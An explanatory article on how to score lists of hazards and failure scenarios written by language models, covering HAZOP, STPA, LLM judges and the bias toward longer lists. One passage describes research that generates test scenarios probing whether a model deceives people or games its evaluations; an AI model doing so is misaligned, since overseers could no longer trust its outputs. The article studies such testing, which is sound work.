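# How to score AI-generated lists of hazards and failures without rewarding length

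## What does it mean to score a list of hazards?

In hazard analysis, a branch of safety engineering, analysts work out how a system could cause harm before it does. Standards for cars, trains and civil aircraft prescribe it. The result is usually a list, which engineers use to decide what safeguards to build.

For decades people wrote lists of hazards and failures in meetings. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write them too, in seconds and at almost any length. In an early attempt, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about a water heater. Somebody then has to judge how good the output is, often with a single number, called the score. The model, person or team that produces a list is its generator, and each entry is an item. Generators differ widely in how many items they write, and a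 longer list can get a higher score without being a better analysis.

### Hazards and failure scenarios

*Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a robot that delivers medicines on a hospital ward. Its rack holds four boxes, one for each of four departments. Pharmacy staff load the boxes and choose a destination on a screen, and the robot drives a preprogrammed route at 2 metres per second. Nurses interviewed for Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* described problems with another robot, Moxi. It got lost between floors, hesitated in front of lift doors and once trapped a nurse in the corner of a lift until it reached its own floor.

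A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, such as "the robot releases medicines at the wrong ward" or "the robot blocks a person's way out". Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, define a hazard more strictly, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are at their worst. A robot parked across a corridor is a hazard under this definition because it does harm when a resuscitation team needs to get past, even though it harms nobody on most nights. Leveson and Thomas also warn against confusing a hazard with its causes. "Battery failure" would not qualify as a hazard because it is a component fault, not the dangerous state that follows.

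A failure scenario describes a chain of events from a cause through a failure to its consequence. For example, someone on the third floor calls the lift, so the doors open there first. The robot does not check the floor number, rolls out and unlocks a box meant for the fourth floor. A nurse takes the infusion bag and a patient gets the wrong drug. The hazard in the middle of this chain (medicines released at the wrong ward) could also result from a mislabelled box, an outdated map or a slip at the pharmacy screen. A list of scenarios therefore tends to be longer than a list of hazards for the same machine, and the two are not directly comparable.

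### Where the lists come from

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that originated in the process industries, a team divides the system into parts, names the properties of each part and applies a fixed set of guide words to each property. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), an international standard for the method, gives seven basic guide words (no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than) and four for time and order (early, late, before, after). Applying "other than" to a box's destination yields a box at the wrong ward, and applying "late" to its arrival yields a delayed dose. Some pairings yield nothing credible. It is hard to see, for example, what "reverse" would mean for a box's weight. If the team splits the robot's trip into six parts with four properties each, the eleven guide words give 264 pairings. Three parts with four properties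 each give 132. IEC says the size of the parts depends on the system's complexity and the stakes, and acknowledges that the choice of properties is partly subjective.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through the components of a system or the steps of a process and write down how each might fail and how that would affect its immediate surroundings and the whole system. For example, if the lock on a medicine box jams open, the local effect is that the box will not close, and the wider effect is that anyone in the corridor can reach the medicines. IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018) also covers ranking the failure modes so that the team can decide which to treat.

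System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, focuses on commands, or control actions, and how they can be unsafe even when every component works. The controller may fail to give a needed command, give one that it should not, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue one for too long or stop it too soon. For example, an "unlock" command sent before the nurse arrives is an unsafe control action. The analysts then write scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could happen.

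The choice of method affects which hazards get listed. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. They combined STPA with a relative of HAZOP that has five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. Many of the hazards they found came from mistimed actions or from someone misreading the state of the system, even though nothing was broken. A component-by-component analysis of the same robot could easily have missed them.

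In red teaming, people or models try to make the system fail. A red team might send the ward robot two orders at once or park a trolley across its route, then record what went wrong. When the system is a chatbot, the attempts are prompts. Unlike lists from the other methods, which contain failures that could happen, a red team's list mostly contains failures that happened at least once.

These lists grow quickly. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, note that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and, from those, 320 scenarios. They ask a language model for a set number of items, 50 per prompt in their experiments, and an engineer then dismisses the incorrect ones. The length of such a list reflects the number the user chose, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous the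 system is or how well the model understood it.

### From list to number

Scoring any list involves rating each item, deciding which items are the same or belong together, and combining the results into one number, whether or not the evaluator writes these steps down.

Raters first check whether each item is valid, meaning that the hazard is possible in the system described. *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, a review, describes a delivery robot called TUG that hospital staff did not use for controlled drugs. The item "a visitor steals morphine from the robot" would be invalid for TUG but valid for a robot that does carry such drugs, so a rater needs the system description as well as the list. Raters may also judge severity, likelihood, novelty or usefulness. Diemert and Weber sorted ChatGPT's text into "correct and useful", "correct but not useful" and "incorrect". They put repeated information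 in the second category, so their rating step also did some of the grouping.

Grouping can change the apparent size of a list by a large factor. In *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), which concerns a robot that helps patients stand up, analysts gave each real-world effect a hazard number and linked their worksheet lines to it. Three lines lead to one hazard, an incorrect position of the patient. Leveson and Thomas do the reverse, refining a single aviation hazard, an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground, into ten sub-hazards about deceleration, acceleration and steering. Neither version is wrong, but an evaluator who counts rows would give the aviation hazard one point before it is refined and ten points after.

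A numerical example shows the effect of combining. Suppose two generators analyse the ward robot and a rater scores each item from 0 to 10 for how serious and plausible it is. The short list has five items, rated 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. The long list has fifty items, with two rated 8, eight rated 5 and forty rated 2. All the items are valid, and the evaluator has sorted possible hazards into six categories (wrong medicine, delay, collision, obstruction, theft, spoilage). The short list covers three categories and the long list covers all six.

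| Rule | How it works | Five items | Fifty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | Add up the ratings of all items | 35 | 136 |
| Average score | Divide that sum by the number of items | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| Best-of-k score (here k = 3) | Average the k highest-rated items | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Coverage | Count the categories with at least one valid item | 3 | 6 |

Every row uses the same ratings, but the long list scores higher on the total and on coverage, while the short list scores higher on the average and on best-of-3.

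Changes to the other two steps have much less effect here. If a stricter rater takes one point off every item, the totals fall to 30 and 86, and the long list still scores higher. If an evaluator decides that the forty weakest items are really five items in different words, the long list's total drops to 66, still well above the short list's 35. The long list stays ahead because a total equals the number of items multiplied by their average rating. With ten times as many items, it needs an average of just over 0.7 points to outscore a short list that averages 7. Merging could remove that advantage if nearly all fifty items were repeats, but a rater would have to be extraordinarily harsh to remove it through the ratings alone.

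The average is not necessarily the right correction. An average of 2.7 doesn't show that two items were rated 8, and it doesn't reflect the three categories that the longer list covered and the short list missed. Whether that matters depends on why the evaluator wanted a score.

### What the score is for

One common purpose of scoring is to compare the systems that generate the lists. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models the same descriptions of driving situations in which a car produces unintended drive force. For each situation, a model had to describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. Another language model, used as an LLM judge in place of a human rater, scored these descriptions from 1 to 5 on set dimensions against a reference by certified engineers. Because each model gave one answer per situation, it could not gain by adding more,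 as it could with an open-ended list.

An evaluator may instead want to find the worst failure, for example to decide whether the robot can go onto the ward on Monday. One item that describes a fatal overdose is enough to decide that. The other forty-nine items matter mainly because somebody has to read through them to find it.

A hospital safety officer who must sign off an analysis needs to know whether it is complete enough. High ratings for every hazard listed would not reassure her much, because she cares about the ones that are missing. HAZOP uses guide words partly for this reason. The IEC describes their role as prompting ideas to maximise the chance of a complete study.

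Finally, developers can use a score as a training reward, adjusting a model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often. Scoring errors do more harm in this use than in the others. If an evaluator overrates one padded list, the error affects only that list, but a reward with the same flaw will push the model towards padding everything it writes.

### Missed and spurious hazards

A list can omit a real hazard or include a spurious one that cannot occur in the system. These errors are rarely equally serious. A spurious item takes an engineer's time to check and may lead to an unnecessary safeguard. A missed hazard gets no safeguard, and on a hospital ward it may go unnoticed until it affects a patient. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) reports a similar imbalance in computer security, where language models had to decide how urgently to deal with software vulnerabilities. Most of their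 errors overstated the urgency, but the rarer errors that understated it posed a more severe risk.

A generator that lists everything it can think of also fails, because people have no reason to respond to an alarm that goes off at every safe scene. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested two models that read images on pairs of construction scenes, with a worker either close to an excavator or well clear of it. The models called 74% and 100% of the safe scenes hazardous. In *SafetyALFRED* (2026), nearly all models reported risks in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had inserted no hazard.

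A score for a list of hazards depends on how many spurious items one real hazard is worth. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) compares systems that filter warnings about software bugs, using 200 warnings of which 160 were false alarms and 40 were confirmed bugs. A system called Evident, which relies on a test harness that a language model builds for each warning, discarded 102 false alarms and no bugs. BugLens, which leaves the final decision to the language model, discarded 127 false alarms but also 14 bugs. Evident therefore leaves engineers 25 more false alarms to read but keeps 14 bugs that BugLens discards. It is the better filter if missing a bug is more than about 1.8 times as bad as reading a false alarm (25 divided by 14), a condition that most safety work easily meets. A filter can also lose fewer bugs without letting through many more false alarms. When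 the researchers told a third system, Codex, to avoid missing bugs, it discarded 11 bugs instead of 18 and let through just one more false alarm.

That calculation was possible because the researchers knew which 40 warnings were real. Nobody has such a list for the ward robot. A rater who reads fifty items can strike out the stolen morphine, but rating those items won't reveal that the generator left out the lift. Scores built only from item ratings can therefore penalise spurious hazards but not missed ones.

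Spurious items can also make omissions harder to notice. Leveson and Thomas suggest that analysts with more than about seven to ten system-level hazards consider grouping them, because a longer list is difficult to review and its gaps are harder to see. Their advice applies to the top level of an analysis, where detail can be added later, and would make no sense as a cap on scenarios. At the top level, a generator that pads its list gives the reviewer more to read and makes her less likely to spot the missing lift.

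## What do current evaluations of AI-written hazard lists count?

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same prompt and the same drawing of a process plant's pipes and instruments, and had each model write a HAZOP worksheet without human help. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to a worksheet prepared by experts. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, at 34.3 per worksheet. But the share of scenarios that were semantically valid, which roughly means they made sense as an account of what could go wrong in the plant, was only 0.19 to 0.37.

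The similarity figure is an F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the model's output that matches the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the output matches. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The meaning of a high F1 score depends on what counts as a match. Suppose experts write "the box unlocks before the nurse arrives" for the ward robot, and a model writes "the box unlocks after the nurse arrives". If the sentences are compared word by word, six of the seven words match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 86%. But the experts' sentence describes a hazard, and the model's describes the robot working as intended. Measures that compare meanings instead of spellings make this mistake less often. Even so, two worksheets about the same plant share equipment names, guide words and stock phrases, which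 makes them fairly similar even if they list different hazards.

To calculate a validity share, an evaluator judges each scenario and divides the number of valid ones by the number the model wrote. A valid scenario that the experts overlooked raises this share but lowers the similarity score, because it matches nothing in the reference.

The count of 34.3 includes both valid and invalid scenarios. At the lowest share of valid scenarios in the study, a worksheet of that length would contain six or seven valid ones, and at the highest it would contain twelve or thirteen. A model that wrote 18 scenarios at the highest share would have as many valid ones as a model that wrote 34 at the lowest. Gemini also listed the most safeguards, 1.79 per deviation, but the models relied heavily on procedural measures, such as instructions to staff, so the number of safeguards overstates the variety of protection.

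### What other studies report

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT carry out STPA on a car's automatic emergency brake and on a system that manages electricity demand. They compared the results with published expert analyses for comprehensiveness (how much an analysis covers) and pertinence (how much of it is to the point). ChatGPT was too unreliable to use alone, but experts who worked with it through repeated exchanges could outperform experts working without it. Prompts written specially for STPA made the output more pertinent, but ChatGPT still tended to be cautious and less comprehensive. In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) automated as much of the hazard analysis for autonomous vehicles as they could and still considered expert review crucial. The models in both studies are now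 several generations old, so we can infer little about current models from their error rates.

Some recent studies mostly report volume. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, describe a workflow that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. Few industrial worksheets are available as a reference, so they compared workflows with each other and relied on experts' qualitative assessments. They expect engineers to spend less effort on drafting and more on review. That is plausible, but the 20 minutes covers only the writing, so the time saved also depends on how long the review takes.

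Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, applied STPA to 100 patents for technical systems. Models asked directly to describe all safety concerns gave about 4 per document. The average rose to 111 when a program listed every combination of sensor, controller, actuator and type of unsafe action, and a model then wrote up each one. For example, a system with three sensors, two controllers, three actuators and four types of unsafe action produces 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 items.

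Such a count is very sensitive to errors in the component list. If a model lists one of the three sensors under two names, the count rises from 72 to 96 without any new hazard. Chen and Fleming found that duplicate names ("front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor" for the same part) were the main reason for lost precision. Qwen VL-Max produced 220 items per document, against 78 to 87 for the other three models, and Chen and Fleming describe its set as larger and more complete. Qwen did identify components more accurately than the others, so some of that lead is probably real. But Chen and Fleming checked the components against reference answers and did not check the unsafe control actions that way, and the total of 220 doesn't show how many items are repeats.

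Other researchers rely on expert judgement. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, had system experts review a model's analysis of a deployable water production system for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, compared ChatGPT and Gemini on STPA and on the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how everyday variation in work can combine to cause an accident. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive and closer to the requested format. Neither model followed up on its earlier answers or treated the system as a whole. A rater who scores one item at a time could easily miss these faults, since each item may look fine by itself.

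Wu and colleagues report in detail how closely models agree with experts on car hazards, using a benchmark of 3,000 cases. Two engineers reviewed each reference answer and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Sixteen of the eighteen model configurations scored above 0.93 out of 1 at naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 on the hazardous event itself, meaning the chain of events and its setting.

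An average across these dimensions can hide a low score on one of them. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.598, but it scored 0.197 on the hazardous event, 0.626 on the physical consequences and 0.971 on the people at risk. Wu and colleagues conclude that models generate hazards much better than they classify risks, though the 0.197 fits poorly with that conclusion. They attribute many low scores to missing context. In one example, the reference describes a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight road and left out the distance. The scenario as printed in their paper gives the distance but no slope, so a model may sometimes lose points for leaving out details it never received.

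| Study | Method | Main figures or findings | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | HAZOP | Up to 34.3 scenarios per worksheet; similarity above 86%; 0.19–0.37 valid | Count, agreement with an expert worksheet, validity |
| Liang and Sin | HAZOP | About 200 rows in 20 minutes | Count, writing time, qualitative expert assessment |
| Fulford and colleagues | HAZOP | Coverage, accuracy and usefulness | Expert review |
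| Kaya and colleagues | STPA and functional resonance | ChatGPT more comprehensive than Gemini | Comparative assessment |
| Chen and Fleming | STPA | 4 items per document without enumeration, 111 with it | Count, agreement with a reference on components only |
| Wu and colleagues | Automotive hazard analysis | At most 0.2 for the hazardous event; usually above 0.93 for people at risk | LLM ratings against expert references |

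None of these figures is a measurement of time saved.

### Who rates the items?

Experts can carefully read a few dozen scenarios, but not thousands. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used both human raters and an LLM judge on a very long list. They took 2,078 computer-based job tasks from a US government database and had GPT-4o-mini describe up to five ways an AI agent could cause trouble in each. (An AI agent is a model that acts towards a goal, for example by using software, as well as answering questions.) This produced 8,356 scenarios, about four per task. The total depends heavily on the limit of five.

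La Malfa and colleagues recruited 45 workers from ten occupations. For each occupation they drew ten scenarios at random from about seventy, and every worker in that occupation rated those ten from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. This produced 450 assessments of about 100 different scenarios, or 1.2% of the list, although they describe it as 450 scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash then rated all 8,356 scenarios on the same criteria.

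| Criterion | Workers' mean | LLM judge's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Connection to the job task | 3.94 | 4.60 |
| Usefulness | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Actionability | 3.62 | 3.37 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 |

The LLM judge rated plausibility higher than the workers did and originality much lower, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its ratings would not make them match the workers' ratings. A combined score can hide these differences. Plausibility and originality add up to 6.99 for the workers and 6.61 for the judge, which looks like near agreement.

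La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the model had been trained on so much text that the scenarios matched familiar patterns. The workers may also have found the scenarios fresh because they know their own jobs better than the literature on AI risk. The scores are consistent with both explanations. The means also come from different sets of scenarios, about 100 for the workers and the full list for the judge, so part of the gap could come from the sample. Comparing both kinds of rater on the same 100 scenarios would show whether it does.

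To test the judge's consistency, the researchers had GPT-4o rate 370 scenarios again. The two models rarely gave the same score, but when the researchers grouped the scores into positive, neutral and negative bands, the models agreed on 98.9% of the scenarios for plausibility. This agreement is weak evidence that either model can spot an implausible scenario, because few scenarios fell outside the positive band. The mean rating was 4.81, so at least nine in ten ratings must be 4 or 5. Two judges who each called 99% of items plausible and picked the exceptions at random would agree about 98% of the time.

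Wu and colleagues ran a more demanding check. Certified engineers and an LLM judge rated 180 model outputs, and the rank correlations between their scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.95 across four dimensions, where 1 would mean the same order. Because the judge, a Qwen model, might favour other Qwen models, the researchers also had GPT-5.5 rate the Qwen outputs. The correlations with the experts changed by at most 0.027. Judging was easier here than in the workplace study, because the judge could compare each answer with an expert's.

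However, correlation measures whether a judge ranks items in the same order as the engineers, not whether it gives them the same ratings. A judge that adds one point to every engineer's rating correlates perfectly with the engineers but lets more items past a fixed pass mark. The extra point would not change which of two lists has the higher average, but it would change the number of items counted as valid in each, and so any score based on that number.

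Completeness is especially hard to judge without a reference list. *HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around GPT-4o that writes hazard reports for work at US Department of Energy sites. GPT-4 rated 20 of the reports by comparing each with its work plan, and the mean was 5.0 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.0 for completeness. Das and colleagues take the accuracy score as confirmation that the system avoids unsupported claims. But a mean of 5.0 can't separate a good report from a slightly worse one, and GPT-4 is closely related to the model that wrote the reports. The completeness score seems more believable because it is lower, but GPT-4 had no independent list of hazards to check for omissions. Das and colleagues leave measuring agreement with human experts to future work.

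### What do the criteria mean?

Studies use the same words for different tests. For Lee and colleagues, a valid scenario must make sense. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) counts a scenario as invalid if it breaks the required file format, leaves out a field, uses a value that is not on the permitted list or ends in a different outcome from the one requested. A scenario can pass all four checks and still describe an impossible flight. Adding examples to the prompt improved average validity by about 52%, which means that the models followed instructions better. This figure should not be compared with Lee and colleagues' 0.19 to 0.37.

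Plausibility is usually a matter of opinion, as in the workplace study, but Mascia and colleagues calculate it from incident reports that pilots, controllers and others have sent to NASA. A scenario consists of a set of causes and an outcome. For each group size, from single causes up to the whole set, they find the share of possible groups that have occurred at least once with that outcome, then add up the shares. A combination that occurred once counts as much as one that occurs every week.

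This formula also rewards length. If every combination of a scenario's causes has a precedent, each group size contributes 1, so a scenario with two causes scores 2 and one with ten causes scores 10. A generator could raise its plausibility score by naming more causes that have occurred together before. Mascia and colleagues also give a second version, which divides the number of groups with a precedent by the number of possible groups and so never exceeds 1. They wrongly present the two versions as equal, and their worked example uses the first.

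Their measure of realism is the similarity between a scenario and the closest past report (a later section discusses checks against real incidents). This favours familiar scenarios by design, whereas scoring novelty favours unfamiliar ones. Neither is a good measure of safety value by itself. "The battery catches fire" is an unoriginal hazard, but a list for a battery-powered robot is bad if it omits it. Novelty matters more when a team already has the obvious hazards and wants to know what else a model can add. Usefulness also depends on the reader, since a valid item is of little use to an engineer who already has it.

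Severity is the criterion that most needs a rater other than the generator. In the workplace study, GPT-4o-mini labelled the severity of its own scenarios, and severity was not among the ten criteria that the workers and the LLM judge rated. The finding that 88% of scenarios about erroneous agent actions are high or critical in severity therefore rests on the generator's own labels.

Wu and colleagues' results show why that is risky. They had models rate each driving scenario for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily people can avoid harm). A table in the automotive safety standard converts these ratings into a risk class. They scored the models by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the individual classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The best model reached 0.514 for severity and 0.261 for the final risk class. A simple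 rule that rated severity mostly by the speed difference between the vehicles, and gave the top rating for pedestrians and cyclists, scored 0.444 for severity, higher than twelve of the eighteen model configurations.

The models rated some cases too high and others too low. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The model rated the situation much harder to control than the experts did, and that one rating moved the case from class B to class D, the highest. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made low ratings more common. The share of safety-relevant cases they put in the class with no special safety requirements rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. An evaluator who weights each item by the model's own severity rating would include these errors in the total.

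### Samples and reviewing time

Rating a random sample is a sensible way to estimate the average quality of a long list. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen items are valid, the margin of error for the valid share is about 9 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100)). This margin is nearly the same whether the full list has 1,000 items or 8,000, but it applies only if the sample is drawn at random from the whole list. La Malfa and colleagues drew scenarios at random within ten occupations, but their database covers 209, and workers in the other 199 might have rated theirs differently.

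Sampling is much worse at finding the items that matter most. The fifty-item list for the ward robot had two items rated 8. A rater who reads ten items at random has a 64% chance of seeing neither. The average of those ten would be a fair estimate of the list's average, but the safety officer could approve the robot without learning about its two most serious hazards. Having an LLM judge rate every item avoids this problem, but the judge makes its own errors, which matter particularly when a score depends on only the few highest ratings.

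Reading the full list can take far longer than writing it. In Lee and colleagues' study the cheapest model produced a worksheet for about one US cent. With a valid share of 0.19 to 0.37, an engineer has to read between three and five scenarios to find one that holds up. If each takes two minutes to check, a valid scenario costs between five and eleven minutes of her time:

reviewing time per valid item = minutes per item / valid share

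The model saves her time only if she would have needed longer than that to think of the scenario herself. This is a rough guide, since some invalid items are obvious and some valid ones take an hour to confirm. At the same two minutes per row, Liang and Sin's 200 rows would take nearly seven hours to check, about twenty times as long as they took to generate. Going through the 8,356 workplace scenarios once, at a minute each, would take 139 hours.

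The work continues after the first reading, because someone has to update the list whenever the design changes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues consider the 320 scenarios in their example very costly to produce and maintain for a team building a system with only five components. A language model reduces the work of producing the scenarios, but the team still has to maintain them.

### Filtering before counting

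Removing weak items before anyone counts them spares the reader, but it can also remove correct ones, as Chen and Fleming's component search shows. A single query to a model found 66% of the components in the reference, with a precision of 57%. Pooling the answers to four differently worded queries raised recall to 92% but cut precision to 17%, so about five in six entries were wrong or repeated. The researchers then checked each candidate with four more queries, merged different names for the same component and kept the candidates that won at least half the votes. Precision rose to 74%, and recall fell to 81%.

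The filter removed most of the spurious entries, but also about one in nine of the real components that the pooled queries had found. Such losses grow in the next step. In the example with three sensors, two controllers and three actuators, dropping one real sensor removes 24 of the 72 items, and an engineer who sees only the final list cannot tell that they are missing.

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, filter scenarios for testing AI agents. Experts wrote seven scenarios for each of sixteen types of risk, and a model used them as a guide to write 100 candidates per type. A different model scored the candidates, and fixed rules helped remove those with serious faults. From the rest, the researchers selected 60 per type, favoring high scores while making sure that the main ways of failing were represented and that no setting or theme dominated. Human experts checked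 a sample. The final set has 1,072 scenarios, or 16 × (60 + 7). Because the quota is fixed, the total would have been the same if the model had written twice as many good candidates, so the generator cannot gain by writing more.

In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues set a pass mark instead of a quota for the scenarios they generate to test whether a model will deceive people or game its evaluations. A second model checks every draft against six criteria: whether it fits the intended risk, has all its parts, is realistic, requires real reasoning, contains a clear decision and differs enough from the scenarios already accepted. To check the last criterion, software represents each scenario's meaning as a list of numbers and flags drafts whose numbers are too close to those of an earlier one. It also looks for recurring plot devices, such as a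 monitoring system that happens to be offline, because two stories can share a plot but few words. A model revises the rejected drafts and resubmits them, up to a set number of times.

Filtering this way makes the count more meaningful, but the count still depends on the filter's settings and the number of revisions allowed. Fewer scenarios pass a stricter similarity threshold. A generator allowed several revisions will also have more accepted items than one allowed a single try, even if their first drafts were equally good. Anyone comparing filtered lists would need to use the same filter and allow the same number of revisions for each.

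Engineers can filter the lists themselves. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes a tool that stops at set points so an engineer can review its work. The engineer first corrects the description of the system. The model then proposes hazards in a fixed format, which makes it quicker to delete duplicates and flag irrelevant entries. Correcting the description first takes less work than striking out every hazard that follows from a mistake in it. The institute gives no figures for the time saved.

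### Does the EU code ask for a number?

The European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI models does not require a minimum number of risk scenarios, a rule that could encourage padding. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to models that pose systemic risk, meaning the most advanced ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Developers who sign it agree to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. The number and level of detail must be appropriate, and developers decide what that means for a given model. Signatories also accept that appropriate measures will often require at least state-of-the-art methods, but this standard covers how they assess risks and sets no target for the number of scenarios.

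## Why do longer lists get higher scores?

Psychologists ran into this problem decades before anyone scored AI-generated lists. They measure creativity with divergent thinking tests, which ask questions that have many possible answers. One of the most common is the Alternate Uses Task, in which a person has a few minutes to write down uses for an everyday object. In *Controlling Rater Effects in Divergent Thinking Assessment*, Pellegrino, Saretzki and Benedek (2025) reanalysed answers from 201 people who were told to list as many uncommon and creative uses as they could for a garbage bag, a paperclip and a rope, with two and a half minutes for each. They gave about eight valid answers per object.

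Friis-Olivarius and Christensen (2019), in *Not Quite Equal Odds*, told their students that they wanted only unusual but realistic uses for an object. They gave the example of a paperclip, where holding paper together is an ordinary use, wearing it as an earring is an unusual one, and flying it to the moon is unrealistic. Psychologists call the number of acceptable answers a person gives that person's fluency. Nobody fixes that number in advance, so scorers have to compare lists of different lengths, as an evaluator does when comparing a five-item hazard list with a fifty-item one.

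### A point for every answer

The obvious way to score a list is to rate each answer and add up the ratings, which tends to favor longer lists because every rated answer adds to the total. In *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests*, Reiter-Palmon, Forthmann and Barbot (2019) give the invented example of a person who lists thirteen uses for a cardboard box. They remove "growing vegetables in it" because it repeats "flowerpot", and "feed the box to your car" because it makes no sense. They rate the other eleven answers from 1 to 5, for a total of 32. "Play hide-and-seek" adds a point to that total even though it gets the lowest possible rating.

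Uniqueness scoring, which Wallach and Kogan set out in 1965, gives a person one point for each answer that nobody else in the sample gave, without rating its quality. If 143 people take the cardboard-box test, as in the same example, three of the eleven answers earn a point: a sieve, a basketball hoop and a tool for measuring a room. The rule is less objective than it looks, because somebody has to decide whether "a brick walkway" and "a brick path" are the same answer.

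Critics soon noticed that people who gave more answers also had more unique ones, a problem called the fluency confound. *A snapshot of creativity* (Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum, 2009) traces the objection to Clark and Mirels in 1970 and credits Hocevar's 1979 studies with showing that uniqueness and fluency (the number of answers) are essentially confounded, so the scores cannot separate them. A later reanalysis of Wallach and Kogan's own data found a correlation of .89 between the two, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

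The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a widely used commercial set, have the same problem. They award originality points for answers missing from a fixed list of common ones, so the standard doesn't depend on how many people take the test. Yet in the 2008 norms for the verbal tests, the median correlation between originality and fluency (the number of answers a person gives) was .88, which means fluency accounts for about 77% of the variation in originality scores.

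Silvia, Winterstein and Willse (2008), in *Rejoinder*, conclude that originality and fluency scores are interchangeable. They argue from discriminant validity, the requirement that measures of different things should not agree too closely. If a test has separate scores for originality and fluency but one almost determines the other, the second score adds very little. The paper is a reply in a journal debate about their proposal to have raters judge the quality of answers, and several objections raised there also apply to hazard lists.

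### Where the correlation comes from

A total score correlates with length even if long lists are no better or worse, item for item, than short ones. Let n be the number of items in a list, m their average rating and T = n × m the total. Write μ for a mean and σ for a standard deviation across generators, and suppose that n and m are independent. The covariance of the total with length is then

Cov(T, n) = μₘσₙ²

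and the variance of the total is

Var(T) = μₘ²σₙ² + μₙ²σₘ² + σₙ²σₘ²

The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Dividing top and bottom by μₙμₘ leaves only the coefficients of variation (CV), each of which is a standard deviation divided by its mean:

r(T, n) = CVₙ / √(CVₙ² + CVₘ² + CVₙ²·CVₘ²)

Suppose lists average 20 items with a standard deviation of 10, and average ratings have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Then CVₙ is 0.5, CVₘ is 0.2, and the correlation between total score and length is about .91. Replacing CVₙ with CVₘ in the numerator gives the correlation between total score and average quality, which is only .37, so ranking these generators by total score mostly ranks them by length.

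| Spread of length (CVₙ) | Spread of average quality (CVₘ) | Correlation of total with length | Correlation of total with average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | .37 | .91 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | .67 | .67 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | .91 | .37 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | .96 | .19 |

Of length and average rating, the one that varies more relative to its mean accounts for more of the variation in total scores. This is usually length, because only ratings have an upper limit. The 154 students in Friis-Olivarius and Christensen's study gave a mean of 9.2 ideas (standard deviation 4.4), and their average ratings had a mean of 2.3 (standard deviation 0.3). The coefficients of variation are therefore 0.48 for length and 0.13 for average rating. If the two are independent, the formula predicts a correlation of .96 between length and total score.

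That figure is partly due to the rating scale, which ran from 1 to 5, so even a worthless idea added a point to a student's total. Shifting the scale to 0 to 4 would not change anyone's rank by average rating, but it would raise CVₘ to 0.23 and lower the predicted correlation to .88. Hazard evaluators who use totals should therefore give invalid items 0 instead of 1, although this removes only a small part of the confound.

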